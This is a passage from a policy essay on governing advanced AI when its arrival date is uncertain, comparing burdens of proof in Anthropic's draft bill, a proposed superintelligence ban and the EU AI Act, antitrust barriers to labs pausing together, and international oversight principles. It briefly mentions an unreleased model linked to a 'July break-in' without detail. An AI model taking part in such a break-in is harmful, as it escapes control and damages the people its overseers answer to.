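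The researchers consider these results tentative, and they are. They rated only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice, and supplied the ratings themselves. The method also identifies what a government should be able to do, but not when it should pay for each ability. Still, governments could adopt two of the suggestions without better evidence because they are cheap. They could choose a lead agency for each kind of crisis, and check whether it has working relationships with AI companies and foreign regulators.

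Sarma and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by sorting policies according to how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to test models and forums for international cooperation would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements make most sense if it is close, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes it is further off. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to state these assumptions and revisit them when, for example, AI can finish software projects lasting several weeks or automate more than half of AI research.

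Some policies are useful on any timeline, but governments will not finish many of them in time if the shortest forecasts are right. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest starting with those that governments can complete quickly. If advanced AI takes decades, early spending on expertise will still have some value, but the money could have gone to more immediate problems.

### Who has to prove what

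Laws can put the burden of proof on the government or on developers, or ban certain systems without requiring proof of danger. That choice determines what happens when nobody is sure whether a system is dangerous.

In October, Politico published Anthropic's draft AI bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

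Showing that a danger is "imminent" requires knowing roughly when it will arrive, and that is unknown. The wide forecast in the previous section gives a danger an 11% chance of arriving within three years. That would be a good reason to prepare, but a government could hardly use it to convince a judge that catastrophe was imminent.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, takes the opposite approach. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Regulators would presumably have to show that a system had a banned trait, but not that it was about to hurt anyone.

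The list would have to define each trait very well, because a trait that is too broad would ban useful systems and one that is too narrow would miss dangerous ones. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) criticizes Sanders' ban as too broad. That same month, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That ban would interfere with fewer ordinary products, but inspectors would need to see inside companies to enforce it.

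Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). A company with a turnover of $65 billion could be fined almost $2 billion, a much stronger deterrent than California's $1 million.

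| Law or bill | Burden of proof | If danger is nearer than expected | If danger is further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Likely to act too late | Few harmless models blocked |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A listed trait is enough | Strong protection, if it becomes law in time and the list is right | People may lose useful AI for years |
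| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate a model itself | Powers already in force, but perhaps not over research | The Commission can leave harmless models alone |

Some lawyers argue that a research exemption in EU law covers companies' internal tests. If they are right, the Commission could keep a dangerous product out of Europe but might have no power over an unreleased model like the one behind the July break-in. Restricting sales in Europe also wouldn't stop a company from training a model elsewhere.

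### Can rivals agree to slow down?

A law that binds every developer would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful. Without one, developers could agree among themselves, but competition law may discourage them, even if the legal threat is weak. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes several kinds of cooperation, including joint testing, accident reporting and an agreement to pause if a model breaches a safety threshold. A joint pause carries the most obvious legal risk, because rivals that agree to produce less can break competition law.

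That threat became real on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press (September 2026) reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

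A full exemption could let companies use safety as cover for limiting competition. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's question in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead also proposes legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research. In the meantime, companies could share accident reports with less legal risk than a joint pause, if they left out commercially sensitive details.

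*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's proposal that every developer be required to show that its safeguards are adequate before going past an agreed threshold. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. Shared rules would address Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, but OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a company would pass the check, so for now a developer could support the proposal without giving anything up.

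Someone would also have to verify that companies kept to the agreement. Mengesha and colleagues find no reliable way for outsiders to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold, and want governments to have the power to check. OpenAI's *AI policy window* supports mandatory national rules based on capabilities, along with compatible international standards. With national rules alone, each government would worry about foreign developers much as companies worry about their rivals.

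Britain wants to begin with common principles. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

None of these principles depends on a timeline, but they may take a long time to become enforceable rules. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. The Compact will probably be too late to help if a dangerous capability arrives in early 2027, but if the capability takes another decade, countries could use the time to turn the principles into inspections and binding limits.

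The United States and China could cooperate sooner on warnings. After a summit in September, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two governments can use this channel without agreeing on when AI will become dangerous. But neither can warn the other about an incident that its own companies haven't disclosed.
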